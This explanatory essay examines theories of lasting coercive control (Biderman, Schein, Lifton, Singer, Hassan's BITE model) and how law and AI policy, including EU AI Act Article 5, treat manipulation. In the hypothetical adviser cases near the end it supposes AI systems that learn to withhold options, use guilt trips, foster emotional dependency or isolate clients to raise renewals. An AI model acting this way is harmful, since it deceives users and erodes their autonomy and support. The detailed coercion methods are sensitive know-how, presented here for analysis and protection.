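Small steps can still add up. In the earlier example, leaving was worth 10 to the client and staying was worth 4. Suppose each step lowers the value of leaving by 1, perhaps because she has one fewer person to help her find a new adviser. After five steps leaving is worth 5 and she would still go, but after seven it is worth 3 and she stays. Anyone who examined only the seventh step would see a loss of 1, which seems too small to leave her without a reasonable choice.

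The early steps also make later influence more effective. Once the client has nobody else to ask, the adviser's opinion carries more weight, even when it is honest, and a hint of disapproval may achieve what would once have required a threat. Theories of lasting control therefore describe a pattern of conduct, usually by dividing it into components. Several originated in research on prisoners held by the Chinese Communists in the early 1950s.

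### Prisoners in Korea and China

*Brainwashing the cybernetic spectator*, a history of the idea in science and film, traces the English word "brainwashing" to 1950, when the American journalist Edward Hunter offered it as a translation of a Chinese phrase. The Korean War made the word famous. *On 'modified human agents'* recounts that in 1952 Colonel Frank Schwable and 35 other captured American airmen publicly confessed to germ warfare. After the armistice, 21 American prisoners and one British prisoner chose to go to China instead of returning home. Press reports blamed sophisticated techniques based on Pavlov's work on conditioning.

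Researchers who interviewed returned airmen for the US Air Force found nothing so exotic. Biderman, in *Communist Attempts to Elicit False Confessions from Air Force Prisoners of War* (1957), concluded that the interrogators had used methods familiar to police and inquisitors for centuries. He sorted them into eight groups:

| Method | Example | Effect on the prisoner |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation | Solitary confinement | He loses social support and depends on the interrogator |
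| Monopolising perception | Darkness or a bare cell | He can attend to little except his predicament |
| Exhaustion | Lack of food or sleep | He is less able to resist |
| Threats | Threats against his family | He becomes anxious and despairs |
| Occasional indulgences | Unexpected favours | He has a reason to comply and cannot get used to hardship |
| Displays of total power | Taking his cooperation for granted | He thinks resistance is futile |
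| Degradation | Filth, insults and no privacy | Resisting damages his self-esteem more than giving in |
| Trivial demands | Enforcing minute rules | He gets into the habit of complying |

Biderman deliberately left out physical torture. He found that interrogators who used violence when seeking a confession were particularly likely to fail. Making a prisoner stand or sit at attention for days helped interrogators because the prisoner seemed to be fighting himself and could later say truthfully that nobody had touched him.

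These methods were meant to make a prisoner compliant. Getting a convincing confession required a further process, which Biderman compared to teaching. The prisoner had to learn to behave like a repentant war criminal who was grateful to his captors for correcting him, though they seldom told him explicitly what they wanted. None of the airmen fully adopted this role.

Biderman's chart can help people to practise control as well as to recognise it. He meant it as a description of abuse, but in December 2002 American military trainers used it to instruct about 24 interrogation staff at Guantánamo Bay, according to documents reproduced in UC Davis' *Military Training Materials*.

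The psychologist Edgar Schein studied civilians in Chinese prisons as well as prisoners of war. Schein, in *Brainwashing* (1960), contrasts the Soviet practice of isolating a prisoner with the Chinese practice of putting him in a cell with others who were further along in their "reform". He describes what happened there in two stages, "unfreezing" and "changing", and his later work added a third, "refreezing":

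1. **Unfreezing** weakened whatever supported the prisoner's existing beliefs. He was hungry, tired and cut off from letters. His cell mates abused him day and night and refused to treat him as anything except a guilty criminal.
2. **Changing** began when he saw that his cell mates sincerely wanted to reform. He came to identify with one or more of them and applied their standards to his own past. He did not have to invent a crime. For instance, he might decide that an innocent letter about a trip through farmland had given the enemy economic information.
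3. **Refreezing** made the new attitudes last. This depended on whether they fitted his other values and whether the people around him supported them.

Many of the changes did not last after the prisoners returned home. Schein thought that perhaps no more than 50 Westerners had gone through the full process, and called successful conversion "a rare outcome". Conversion required a skilfully run prison and some predisposition in the prisoner.

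His account also shows that a person can be isolated without being alone. A man in a crowded cell is isolated from anyone who might take his side. The adviser in case F could isolate his client in the same way by surrounding her with new friends who were all his satisfied customers.

### From prisons to cults

The psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton interviewed 15 Chinese citizens and 25 Westerners who had been through "thought reform", the Communists' own name for the programme. Lifton (1961), in *Thought Reform and the Psychology of Totalism*, identified eight themes of what he called ideological totalism:

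- **Milieu control:** the group controls communication, including, as far as it can, what members say to themselves.
- **Mystical manipulation:** leaders plan experiences that seem to members to arise spontaneously.
- **The demand for purity:** members must separate good from evil absolutely, in the world and in themselves.
- **The cult of confession:** they repeatedly confess and criticise one another.
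- **Sacred science:** the doctrine is beyond question and also claims to be scientific.
- **Loading the language:** clichés reduce complicated questions to slogans.
- **Doctrine over person:** when experience conflicts with doctrine, members must distrust their experience.
- **The dispensing of existence:** outsiders have, usually only in a metaphorical sense, no right to exist.

In *Thought Reform and the Psychology of Totalism*, Lifton found most of these themes somewhere in the Judeo-Christian tradition. He thought the signs of religious totalism were excessive control, pervasive guilt and an insistence on human worthlessness, all within a closed system of truth. More balanced religious settings, in his view, stress people's worth as well as their limits and allow commitment without condemning nonbelievers. He added that every major religion had shown both tendencies, so each setting had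 to be judged separately.

Margaret Singer, a psychologist who also researched thought reform in the 1950s, later became a leading expert witness in court cases about cults. She proposed six conditions for thought reform, which Hassan (2020), in *The BITE Model of Authoritarian Control*, sets out:

1. Control the person's time, especially time to think, and physical surroundings.
2. Create powerlessness, fear and dependency, while providing models of the new behaviour.
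3. Use rewards, punishments and experiences to suppress the person's old behaviour and attitudes.
4. Use them also to produce the behaviour and attitudes that the leaders want.
5. Maintain a closed system of logic in which dissenters feel that their doubts show something wrong with them.
6. Keep recruits unaware that anyone has an agenda to control or change them.

The sixth condition resembles the covertness that Susser and colleagues require for manipulation. It does not fit Biderman's prisoners, who knew that their captors wanted to change them. It may not fit case F either, since the adviser could be open about preferring that his client not discuss her affairs with her family.

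Armies are a hard case for all these lists. Military training controls recruits' time, clothing and sleep, and rewards obedience. Singer argued that it is still very different from a cult, because soldiers are paid, get leave, can see relatives who criticise the army, and are free to go when their term ends. Hassan replies that some recruiters lie and that boot camps do practise mind control. They disagree more about how much the freedom to leave afterwards should count than about what happens in a boot camp.

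### Coercive control as a crime

In *Coercive Control* (2007), the sociologist Evan Stark criticised police and courts for treating domestic abuse as a series of separate assaults and judging each by the injury it caused. This approach missed partners who isolated women from their friends, took their money and laid down rules for how they dressed, cooked or spent the day. The violence in such relationships might be frequent but minor, or there might be none. Stark therefore described coercive control as mainly an offence against a person's liberty. His work influenced lawmakers in several countries, and some schemes for labelling AI conversations now borrow from the idea.

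In England and Wales, section 76 of the Serious Crime Act 2015 made controlling or coercive behaviour a crime, with a maximum sentence of five years. The prosecution has to prove four things:

1. The defendant repeatedly or continuously behaved towards the other person in a controlling or coercive way.
2. The two were "personally connected" at the time.
3. The behaviour had a serious effect on the other person.
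4. The defendant knew, or ought to have known, that it would.

The behaviour has a serious effect if it makes the victim fear on at least two occasions that the defendant will use violence against her, or if it causes her alarm or distress that substantially disrupts her usual daily activities. The Act does not define "controlling" or "coercive", but government guidance does, and gives examples such as isolating people from sources of support and regulating their everyday behaviour.

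Section 76 avoids two difficulties in philosophical definitions. The word "repeatedly" lets a court consider the whole pattern, and "ought to have known" means the prosecution need not show that the defendant had a plan. A defendant has a defence if he believed he was acting in the other person's best interests and his behaviour was reasonable, but not if he made her fear violence.

Case F probably falls outside the offence, however closely the adviser's conduct resembles an abusive husband's. The offence applies only to people who are personally connected, meaning that they are or have been partners, are relatives, or share parental responsibility for a child. An adviser and his client are normally none of these. The limit may be sensible, since employers, coaches and religious orders also regulate people's lives, and a wider offence would require courts to decide when this goes too far.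 But the limit is based on a decision about where criminal law should intervene, so it doesn't help determine whether the client is under control.

### Undue influence

The client in case F could more easily turn to the doctrine of undue influence, under which a court can set aside a gift, will or contract. Under English law, she can challenge a contract by proving either that the adviser put improper pressure on her, or that she placed trust and confidence in him and the transaction calls for an explanation. In the second case, he would have to show that she acted freely, and evidence that she had independent advice would help him. This is harder for him to show because he cut her off from her family's advice.

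The second route can succeed even when nobody threatened or deceived anyone. In *Allcard v Skinner* (1887), a woman joined a religious sisterhood, took a vow of poverty and gave the sisterhood her property. Its rules forbade her to seek advice from outsiders without the superior's permission. The Court of Appeal thought she would have been entitled to recover whatever remained of her property when she left the order, but she lost because she had waited about six years to sue. Challenging a will is harder because English courts do not presume undue influence in those cases, so the challenger has to prove it.

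California law defines undue influence as "excessive persuasion" that overcomes a person's free will and results in inequity. Courts consider how vulnerable the victim was, how much authority the influencer appeared to have, what tactics the influencer used, and whether the outcome was fair. The tactics include controlling a person's contact with others, access to information or sleep. According to Psychiatric Times' *Putting the New Framework into Practice* (2022), the 2014 law containing this definition grew out of research on elder abuse, and the state's Probate Code uses the same definition.

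These doctrines concern a particular transaction, so a court considering undue influence would look mainly at the contract. If the adviser isolates his client for two years and she then renews at a fair price, the court may find nothing that needs explaining, even if she has lost much of her independence. Section 76 would cover that loss if she and the adviser were married.

### What the BITE model covers

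Steven Hassan joined Sun Myung Moon's Unification Church in 1974, at 19, and left in 1976 after former members persuaded him that Moon had lied. He became a counsellor and campaigner against what he calls destructive cults, and published the BITE model in 1988. The letters stand for control of behaviour, information, thought and emotion.

Three of the components, behaviour, thought and emotion, come from Leon Festinger's theory of cognitive dissonance, which holds that people dislike inconsistency between what they do, think and feel, and try to reduce it. A group that changes what members do can therefore expect some change in what they think and feel. Hassan added information because people need it to decide how to act, and a group can defraud or control them by restricting what they learn. He acknowledges that information overlaps with the other three. It also seems to be a different kind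 of thing, since it reaches a person from outside rather than being part of them.

| Component | What it covers | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | What members do, and where and with whom they do it | Controlling sleep, diet, clothing or money; requiring permission for major decisions; imprisonment |
| Information | What members can find out, and what leaders find out about them | Lying; discouraging contact with former members; getting members to spy on one another |
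| Thought | How members interpret what they learn | Dividing people into "us" and "them"; chanting to suppress doubts; forbidding critical questions |
| Emotion | What members feel, especially about leaving | Guilt; extremes of praise and condemnation; predictions of illness or damnation for those who leave |

Hassan says that the more items are present under each component, the more controlling the group or relationship is, but he does not weight the items. Freedom of Mind's *Dr. Steven Hassan's BITE Model of Authoritarian Control* (2023), the current checklist from his organisation, has one entry for controlling clothing and hairstyles and another for murder. It says that few items are universal and advises users to apply the model within a second model, the "influence continuum".

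The continuum runs from ethical to unethical influence. At the ethical end, people know who is recruiting them, what the group believes and what will happen if they say yes, and the group respects their individuality and critical thinking. At the unethical end, groups use deception and want dependence and obedience. The user collects evidence under the four BITE headings and then judges where the group or relationship belongs on the continuum. Hassan lists developing a numerical score among the tasks for future research.

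Case F fits at least two of the components. The adviser limits his client's information by restricting whom she listens to, and he is gaining influence over her money, which comes under behaviour. It is unclear from the description whether he also teaches her to distrust her family or makes her afraid to leave. But the omission in case B also matches an item, "deliberately withhold information", and the guilt trip in case C matches one under emotion. Matching one item therefore does not distinguish lasting control from an afternoon of hard selling. Anyone using the model also has to ask how long the influence lasted, how the items worked together and whether the client could still get away.

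Hassan proposes addressing such questions with a framework by the law professor Alan Scheflin, who asks about the influencer's identity and motives, the methods, the circumstances, the target's vulnerability and the consequences. BITE mainly covers the methods, and when used this way it is more like an interviewer's checklist than a test.

### The 2020 survey

In his doctoral dissertation, Hassan tried to support the model with statistical evidence. He posted an anonymous online survey for less than two weeks on his websites and social media pages, and in Reddit groups for former Mormons, Jehovah's Witnesses, Scientologists and members of multi-level marketing companies. People also passed the link to friends and relatives. Of the 1,044 participants, 82.75% said they were former members of a high-control group, and about 71% had grown up in their group.

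They rated 132 statements on a scale from 1 ("never") to 6 ("always"). Hassan then used principal component analysis, which finds the combinations of answers that account for the most variation between people. The first component accounted for 35% of the variation and the next three for 6.9%, 4.9% and 2.5%. He kept only the first and named it "authoritarian control".

A statement's loading is its correlation with that component. Hassan listed the 51 statements with loadings of about 0.65 or more, which came very unevenly from the four parts of the model:

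| Part of the model | Statements in survey | Statements with high loadings | Highest loading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | 31 | 6 | Pressure to obey despite disagreeing with the rules (0.773) |
| Information | 33 | 11 | Invented positive stories to reinforce commitment (0.748) |
| Thought | 29 | 16 | An "us vs. them" policy (0.843) |
| Emotion | 39 | 18 | A terrible fate for those who deviate from the group's techniques (0.819) |

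Hassan recommends BITE to courts because it describes concrete, observable behaviour. Yet fewer than a fifth of the behaviour statements had high loadings, compared with more than half of the thought statements. Some of those thought statements, such as "Alternative belief systems were wrong" (0.780), describe a doctrine that many religions and political parties share. A high score could therefore reflect severe control or membership of a strict religion that people can leave without much difficulty.

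### One factor and two coefficients

The survey does not show that behaviour, information, thought and emotion are four separate dimensions of control. If they were, we would expect answers about information to correlate more strongly with each other than with answers about emotion, and likewise for the other dimensions. Hassan could have tested this by checking whether four related factors fitted the data better than one, but he does not report doing so. He writes that the four BITE components explained 49.33% of the variation, but this figure is the total for the first four statistical components, and he reports nothing that links those to behaviour, information, thought and emotion.

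He answers that control was always the central feature and that he expected the parts to overlap. This is a reasonable defence of using the questionnaire as a single scale of control, but not of using it to report separate levels of, say, thought control and emotional control. The four headings could still help organise an interview, just as a doctor asks separately about symptoms that usually occur together.

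The answers may also have more than one dimension. *A New Framework* (2022), a version of the study published in Psychiatric Times, repeats Hassan's view that the remaining 65% of the variation was mainly noise. An eigenvalue measures how much variation a component accounts for, where 1 is the amount in a single statement. The first four eigenvalues were 46.3, 9.1, 6.5 and 3.3. If 1,044 people had answered 132 unrelated questions at random, the largest would have been only about 1.8. The second, third and fourth components therefore probably reflect something real, which might be part of the BITE model or only a difference between former Mormons and former Jehovah's Witnesses.

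Hassan also reports two very high values of Cronbach's alpha, which measures how consistently people answer a set of questions. The first is .98 (.982 in his results table), for all 132 statements. The second is .93, for a "130-item inventory", and he says that it also applies to the single factor. He does not explain the difference, and dropping two of the 132 statements could hardly have caused it.

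Either figure is less impressive than it looks, because alpha rises with the number of questions. If *k* is the number of questions and *r* is the average correlation between them, standardised alpha is

α = *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*).

With 132 questions and an average correlation between them of only 0.1, alpha is 13.2/14.1, or about 0.94. With ten questions and the same average correlation, it is 0.53. An alpha of 0.982 for 132 questions implies an average correlation of about 0.29, which is decent but not unusually high.

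Alpha also cannot show what a questionnaire measures. Someone who hated a former employer might agree with 132 complaints about the company, and the answers of many such people would produce a high alpha whether or not the complaints were accurate. Hassan's statements are especially open to this problem because none was reverse-scored. A person inclined to agree with any criticism of the group would score high on all four parts, which would also strengthen the single factor.

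William Chambers, Michael Langone and colleagues published the older Group Psychological Abuse Scale in 1994, after giving 112 statements to 308 former members of 101 groups. They used factor analysis to reduce these to 28 statements on four subscales: compliance, exploitation, mind control and anxious dependency. Former members' answers can therefore form several clusters, but these differ from Hassan's four categories, and information has no subscale of its own. With 28 statements, an average correlation of 0.1 between them would give an alpha of only about 0.76, so the scale's length inflates alpha less. But this scale also relied on former members' descriptions of groups they had left.

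### Who was missing from the survey

The sociologist Introvigne objects that Hassan asked people who already believed a cult had harmed them whether they recognised the things that cults supposedly do. Many probably knew the BITE model already, since some came to the survey from Hassan's own pages. The survey also had no proper comparison group. It included some organisations that Hassan considered harmless, such as the Boy Scouts, but he does not report how their members scored. If former Jehovah's Witnesses scored much higher on average than former Scouts, that would be some evidence that the questionnaire can tell groups apart, while similar averages would be evidence that it can't.

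Hassan concedes much of this. He describes his participants as a convenience sample, which he says limits how far the results generalise, and says that they may already have known his work. He also explains that a better sample is hard to get because controlling groups keep current members away from researchers or coach them in what to say, and some former members do not realise that their group was controlling. These problems make closed groups hard to study, but they would not have stopped him from surveying former soldiers, nuns or Scouts.

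Introvigne's second objection is that the items are so broad that they could describe many religious, political or corporate groups, and that people will apply them to whichever groups they dislike. Hassan replies that the model concerns specific behaviour, not beliefs. He compares it to American law, which he says lets people believe in the spiritual value of handling poisonous snakes but has banned the practice. His reply is convincing for items such as sleep deprivation and imprisonment, but much less so for "alternative belief systems were wrong", which had one of the highest loadings.

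Defenders also point to the model's practical record. Hassan says that tens of thousands of people have reported that it helped them recognise a destructive group and leave. These reports show that people find BITE helpful, but those who found it unhelpful had less reason to write to him. An article in the FBI's *Law Enforcement Bulletin* used the model to explain how traffickers control their victims, and a programme for survivors of sex trafficking drew on it. BITE has less of a record in court. Hassan notes that prosecutors deliberately left it and theories of thought reform out of their case against Keith Raniere, the leader of the group NXIVM, who received a 120-year sentence for crimes that included sex trafficking.

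Both men have a stake in the argument. Hassan sells services based on the model. Freedom of Mind marks it as a trademark and uses the checklist to advertise courses for former members, families and professionals. He also writes that he did the doctorate partly to become a more credentialed expert witness. Introvigne has long opposed anti-cult campaigns and founded the Center for Studies on New Religions, a network of scholars. His objection to the sample is still sound, and Hassan accepts much of it. His further claim that BITE is only the old idea of brainwashing under a new name depends on a much longer dispute.

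### The dispute over brainwashing

Kent and Lindquist, in *Contextualizing Debates About Brainwashing Within the Discipline of Sociology* (2019), attribute part of this dispute to the fact that "brainwashing" can mean either a programme that a group runs or a state that a person ends up in. A group might run an intense programme that fails with nearly everyone. Low conversion rates would then be evidence that the programme is ineffective, but not that it doesn't exist.

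The best-known evidence of this kind is the sociologist Eileen Barker's study of the Unification Church in Britain, *The Making of a Moonie* (1984). She followed about 1,000 people who had attended the church's residential workshops near London in 1979. Around 90% did not join. About 8% joined for more than a week, and fewer than 4% were still members two years later. Hassan describes his own recruitment to the same church in America as a "psychological abduction" in all but force. Barker's figures, however, indicate that the church's methods were not generally irresistible.

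The figures are weaker evidence about what happens to people who stay. Suppose 40 of 1,000 guests are still members after two years. The church might have suited those 40 best, or it might have made it very hard for them to leave. A low recruitment rate is compatible with both. The sociologist Benjamin Zablocki thought brainwashing was mainly a way of keeping members, and suggested studying what members would lose by leaving. A Jehovah's Witness who expects relatives to shun her if she leaves has a strong reason to stay, even if she no longer believes and nobody has altered her mind.

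Most participants in Hassan's survey grew up in their groups and so never chose to attend a workshop. Their answers suggest that the control had limits. About 40% said they left because they became disillusioned, and 28% because of information they found on the Internet. Fewer than 2% left through counselling. Because almost all the participants had left their groups, we cannot use these figures to estimate how many people stayed. The figures are consistent with Hassan's view that groups can benefit from controlling information.

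Critics also say that brainwashing theories deny people's free will, which nobody can test. Zablocki replied that brainwashing has nothing to do with free will in that sense. Janja Lalich, a sociologist and former member of a political cult, prefers the term "bounded choice", meaning that members still choose and remain responsible for what they do, but within a very narrow range of options. This describes case F well, because the client decides for herself whether to renew, but for two years the adviser has been deciding whom she hears from first.

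Kent and Lindquist point out that Barker later came close to this position. After interviewing a convicted terrorist who had been groomed as a suicide bomber, Barker concluded in 2013 that social influences had controlled the woman's mind to an "almost irresistible and irreversible degree". She thought something similar might happen in some closed communities. This is compatible with her earlier findings, since a technique can fail with most people at a weekend workshop and still be powerful when used on isolated people over a long period.

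Personal history and money have made it harder for scholars to agree. Kent and Lindquist report that scholars on both sides have testified as paid experts and that some have worked with the groups they studied. Lalich had belonged to a political cult, and Dick Anthony, a leading critic of brainwashing theories, was a devotee of the spiritual teacher Meher Baba.

American courts have been sceptical. In *United States v. Fishman* (1990), a federal judge in California excluded Singer's testimony because theories of coercive persuasion by religious cults were not well enough established. Introvigne treats this as decisive, and adds that the European Court of Human Rights found in 2010 that there was no accepted scientific definition of mind control. But the American ruling was about what an expert may tell a jury. A court can doubt a general theory of brainwashing and still find, on the evidence,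 that a man stopped a woman from speaking to her family.

Introvigne also rejects comparisons with abusive families and human trafficking, because people join and leave religious movements voluntarily. This assumes what the other side disputes. Most of the guests at Barker's workshops did come and go voluntarily, but that is much less obviously true of someone whose parents brought her into a group as a baby and who will lose them if she leaves.

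The argument has recently moved to trafficking law. Religion Watch's *Brainwashing's second act still targeting religion* (2026) summarises an article in which Introvigne and Marco Respinti accuse prosecutors in Argentina of treating volunteer work in religious communities as forced labour. Courts rejected some of these cases and others are pending. Introvigne says that when members denied being victims, their denial "was taken as evidence that they had been manipulated".

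If that is accurate, nothing the members said could have counted against the accusation. Someone investigating case F could make the same mistake by treating the client's loyalty to her adviser as a symptom. It would be better to check whether she can still telephone her brother without the adviser finding out, look at a rival's prices, and end the contract without losing anything else she depends on. The answers would be evidence of how much control he has, even if she insists that she is happy with him.

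## How AI law and company policies define manipulation

The coercive control offence in England and Wales does not cover case F, because an adviser and his client are neither partners nor relatives. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, does not require such a relationship. Article 5 bans a short list of AI practices. The first two bans, in points (a) and (b), concern manipulation and the exploitation of vulnerable people, and have applied since 2 February 2025.

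### The wording of Article 5

The original proposal for the Act covered only "subliminal techniques". As the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains, amendments from the European Parliament added manipulative and deceptive ones. Point (a) now has four conditions, which the European Commission's *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* set out. All four must hold at once:

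1. Someone places an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system uses subliminal techniques, or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques".
3. The objective or effect is to materially distort people's behaviour. The technique must appreciably impair their ability to make an informed decision, so that they decide something they otherwise would not have.
4. The result is significant harm to them or to others, or is reasonably likely to be.

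Instead of the techniques, point (b) covers exploiting a vulnerability that comes from someone's age, disability or "specific social or economic situation". It also omits the reference to an informed decision, since the people it protects may be less able to make one. The remaining conditions are the same.

The Act leaves most of these terms undefined, and the Commission wrote its guidelines partly to explain them. The guidelines are not binding (European Commission, *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices*, 2025), and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The bans were two days old when the guidelines first came out, and no court had ruled on them, so the Commission borrowed heavily from consumer law.

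**Technique.** The European Commission reads "subliminal" to cover both words that flash past too quickly to read and influence that people notice without realising how it works or what it does to their decisions. One example is misdirection, in which a system draws attention to some content so that people miss other content. This reading is close to what Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum mean by hidden influence, and it might cover the surgeon who quotes only the survival rate.

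Under the AI Act, "purposefully manipulative" techniques need not be hidden. Recital 29, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, includes techniques that people are aware of but "are not able to control or resist". These can include guilt trips, which are hard to classify as manipulation under the hidden-influence account. But the Commission is not entirely consistent about this. When it contrasts manipulation with lawful persuasion, it writes that people in "manipulative interactions" lack awareness of the techniques or their impact.

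Despite the word "purposefully", no human has to intend the manipulation. The Commission says that a system may learn manipulative techniques from its training data, or because the people who rate its answers approve of them. It makes an exception for "merely incidental" behaviour if the company took appropriate precautions.

Either the objective or the effect is enough. The objective can be the company's or implicit in the system itself. If there is no such objective, a regulator need only show that the technique is likely to have the effect.

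**Impaired decision.** According to the Commission, an informed decision requires knowing the available options, their risks and benefits, and how the AI system might affect one's behaviour. Regulators should normally ask how the technique would affect an average member of the group it targets. If the system tailors its messages to one person, regulators may instead consider the effect on that person.

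**Significant harm** can be physical, psychological or financial. Regulators should consider how severe and lasting it is, how many people it affects, how vulnerable they are, and whether smaller effects add up.

AI researchers distinguish process harm, the wrong done by undermining someone's reasoning, from outcome harm, the damage that follows. Point (a) requires both. It is closest to the philosophical view that manipulation makes deliberation worse, but few philosophers who hold that view would also require the target to suffer serious damage.

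### The adviser cases under Article 5

Suppose that an AI system did everything the adviser does. The guidelines do not discuss these cases, so the answers below are estimates.

| Case | Prohibited technique? | Impaired decision? | Significant harm? | Banned under point (a)? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B: omits the cheaper rival | Probably | Probably | Usually not | Usually not |
| C: open guilt trip | Perhaps | Unclear | Usually not | Usually not |
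| F: two years of isolation and monitoring | Probably, as a pattern | Probably | Quite possibly | Quite possibly |
| G: learns B and C from training | Probably | Probably | Usually not | Usually not |

In case B, everything the system tells the client is true, but the Commission cites a consumer-law ruling that even accurate information can mislead if its presentation distorts a decision. The client is also unaware of one of her options. Probably the only reason the ban does not apply is that paying somewhat too much for a contract is not significant harm. The ban could apply if the omission led her to leave her life savings in a bad investment.

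Case C is more doubtful because the client knows her options and can see what the system is doing. A regulator would have to show that guilt substantially reduced her ability to decide. Even then, an unwanted renewal would rarely harm her enough to meet the legal standard.

Case G is easier to classify under the Act than under many philosophers' accounts. The company cannot avoid the ban by showing that nobody told the software to omit the rival or use guilt. Training kept the behaviour because it raised renewals, so it does not look incidental either. But the ban applies only if the software causes significant harm, and the Commission's approach has the odd result that a large total loss may not count if it is spread across many people. Suppose the software makes a million clients each overpay by €40 a year, for a total of €40 million. The Commission counts the number of people affected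 towards significance, but it also says that the effects on each individual should be "material and significant", which a €40 loss probably is not.

Case F is the most likely to qualify. The client could lose her family's support as well as her money, and Recital 29 includes harms that build up over time. A regulator would still have to treat two years of remarks about her brother and requests for bank statements as one technique, and connect it to the harm.

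Point (b) would apply only if the system exploited one of the listed vulnerabilities, for instance by targeting clients who were old or heavily in debt. The Commission says loneliness does not count, because anyone can be lonely, though exploiting it might still fall under point (a). Point (b) would therefore not cover a system that isolated lonely clients because they were the easiest to isolate.

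A practice that Article 5 permits may still be illegal. EU consumer law prohibits misleading and aggressive commercial practices whether or not they cause significant harm, and the Digital Services Act bans online platforms from using "dark patterns", meaning designs that mislead or pressure people into choices they did not intend. Cases B, C and G fit consumer law better than Article 5, although a trader does not generally have to advertise a competitor.

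### Enforcement and the 2026 amendments

Breaking an Article 5 ban can cost a company up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. National authorities were originally responsible for enforcement, and anyone with grounds to suspect a violation can complain to them.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, left points (a) and (b) unchanged but changed who enforces them. The Commission's AI Office now has sole responsibility for most systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model, and for those built into very large online platforms and search engines. A company that builds a companion chatbot on its own model will usually answer to the AI Office, while one that uses another company's model will usually answer to a national authority.

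The amendment also banned AI systems that generate realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. These bans took effect on 2 December 2026 (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026). A provider breaks them if its system is intended to produce such material, or if the material is a foreseeable and reproducible result and the provider lacks adequate safeguards. The bans have no separate test of significant harm. Lawmakers could do without one because they could describe the forbidden output precisely, which is much harder with manipulation.

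### Vague terms and slow harm

*Strengthening the EU AI Act* (Franklin, Tomei and Gorman, 2023) criticised a draft of the Act for leaving its main concepts undefined. It proposed identifying purposeful manipulation by the incentives, intent and covertness that Carroll and colleagues had described. It also proposed that an "informed decision" should involve comprehension, accurate information, an understanding of the AI's influence, and no manipulation. The last requirement would make the Act's test partly circular, because a regulator who found manipulation would already have found an impaired decision, and the Act's separate condition that the decision be impaired would be redundant.

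Their objection about preferences is stronger. A system might change what people like long before it changes what they do, as a recommender could by gradually giving someone a taste for angry posts. The Commission's guidelines partly answer this objection, because they treat interference with the formation of opinions and beliefs as part of the distortion. But the Act still requires the person to make a different decision, and the longer the delay, the harder it will be to connect that decision to the system.

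Joshua Krook's *Manipulation and the AI Act* also focuses mainly on slow harm, and examines therapy chatbots. Such a chatbot could reinforce a user's low mood over months or years through conversations that each seem insignificant. Krook accepts that the Act covers accumulated harm but thinks it is unlikely to prevent harm of this kind. Telling users that they are talking to a machine may not help either, since they can become attached to it anyway. Krook cites evidence that such labels can even increase users' trust.

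The Commission lists a companion app that makes users emotionally dependent, and so risks suicidal behaviour, as an example of psychological harm. It says a companion app with a human-like design that makes users "more engaged", without unhealthy dependency, is not likely to cause significant harm. The two apps could look identical at launch, because the difference lies in what later happens to their users.

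Suppose a user becomes severely depressed after a year of nightly conversations with an AI app. The company might argue that she was lonely when she started and would have become depressed anyway, and the Commission excludes harm from outside factors that the company could not foresee. Comparing many users with similar people who did not use the app could show its average effect, but not what caused her depression. The average effect may be enough for a regulator, because Article 5 also applies when significant harm is only reasonably likely. So the Act can in principle cover harm that develops slowly, but someone has to collect the evidence, most of which the company holds.

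There is still a good case for a high threshold. Article 5 bans practices outright, while other parts of the Act only require precautions. The Commission says Article 5's terms should therefore be read narrowly, given the size of the fines and how much the bans restrict people's freedom. Under Recital 29, ordinary lawful advertising is not in itself harmful manipulation. Without the threshold, a regulator with a broad view of manipulation could act against any chatbot that flattered its users. A vague definition is also less dangerous when it applies only to serious harm, because fewer harmless businesses have to worry about whether it covers them.

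The Act allows some methods that most philosophers would call manipulative. In one of the Commission's examples, a therapeutic chatbot uses subliminal techniques to get people to stop smoking. The Commission says this is not likely to cause significant harm, because the discomfort of quitting is temporary and the benefits outweigh it. That reasoning does not address the objection that people are being influenced without their knowledge.

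### The Code of Practice

Article 5 applies to AI systems that people put on the market or use. A separate part of the Act sets obligations for developers of the general-purpose models underlying such systems. Developers can show that they meet these obligations by following the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. For the most capable models, the code lists four "systemic risks" that every signatory must assess: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control over AI, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation.

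The Code describes harmful manipulation as the strategic distortion of behaviour or beliefs, aimed at large populations or at people who make high-stakes decisions. The means can include persuasion, deception and personalised targeting, and the Code emphasises long conversations and influence that people cannot reasonably detect. Signatories must evaluate whether their models create an unacceptable risk of such manipulation, reduce the risk if necessary, and report to the AI Office.

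This is broader than Article 5 because a change in beliefs is enough and the means include persuasion, but narrower because it must affect far more people than one client and her adviser. The Code would apply to Case G only if a model made it easy to do the same thing to a large part of the population. The developer would then have to consider what its model enables other companies to do, even if the developer never sold a contract itself.

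### Three companies' policies

OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how the company wants its models to behave, forbids the assistant from steering users in pursuit of its own agenda. The versions from late 2025 list psychological manipulation, concealing relevant facts and selective emphasis as examples. Such steering resembles Habermas's concealed strategic action, in which someone pretends to seek understanding while pursuing a private goal.

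In case B, however, the agenda would belong to the adviser's firm, not the assistant. OpenAI's separate honesty rule fits the case better. By default, the assistant should not deliberately withhold information that would materially change the user's understanding, because OpenAI treats doing so as lying by omission. The existence of a cheaper rival seems to be such information. Case C depends on what counts as "psychological manipulation", and OpenAI offers no detailed test for that.

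Anthropic's constitution for its model Claude, published in January 2026, combines several philosophical accounts of manipulation. It tells Claude not to exploit psychological weaknesses or bypass people's rational agency, which resembles both Susser and colleagues' account and the older idea that manipulation gets around deliberation. Claude may appeal to emotion or self-interest only when the appeal is accurate and relevant, much as in Noggle's trickery account. The constitution also treats Claude's reluctance to disclose how it is influencing someone as a warning sign, much like Breakey's sunlight test.

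Case C is clear under the requirement of accuracy and relevance. Claude could remind the client of a promise she had made if it was relevant to her decision, but could not invent hurt feelings to keep her. The disclosure test would not help here, because an open guilt trip passes it. Anthropic also says that businesses using Claude may restrict what it does for their customers but may not turn it against them, so a business's instruction to use false urgency would not be a defence.

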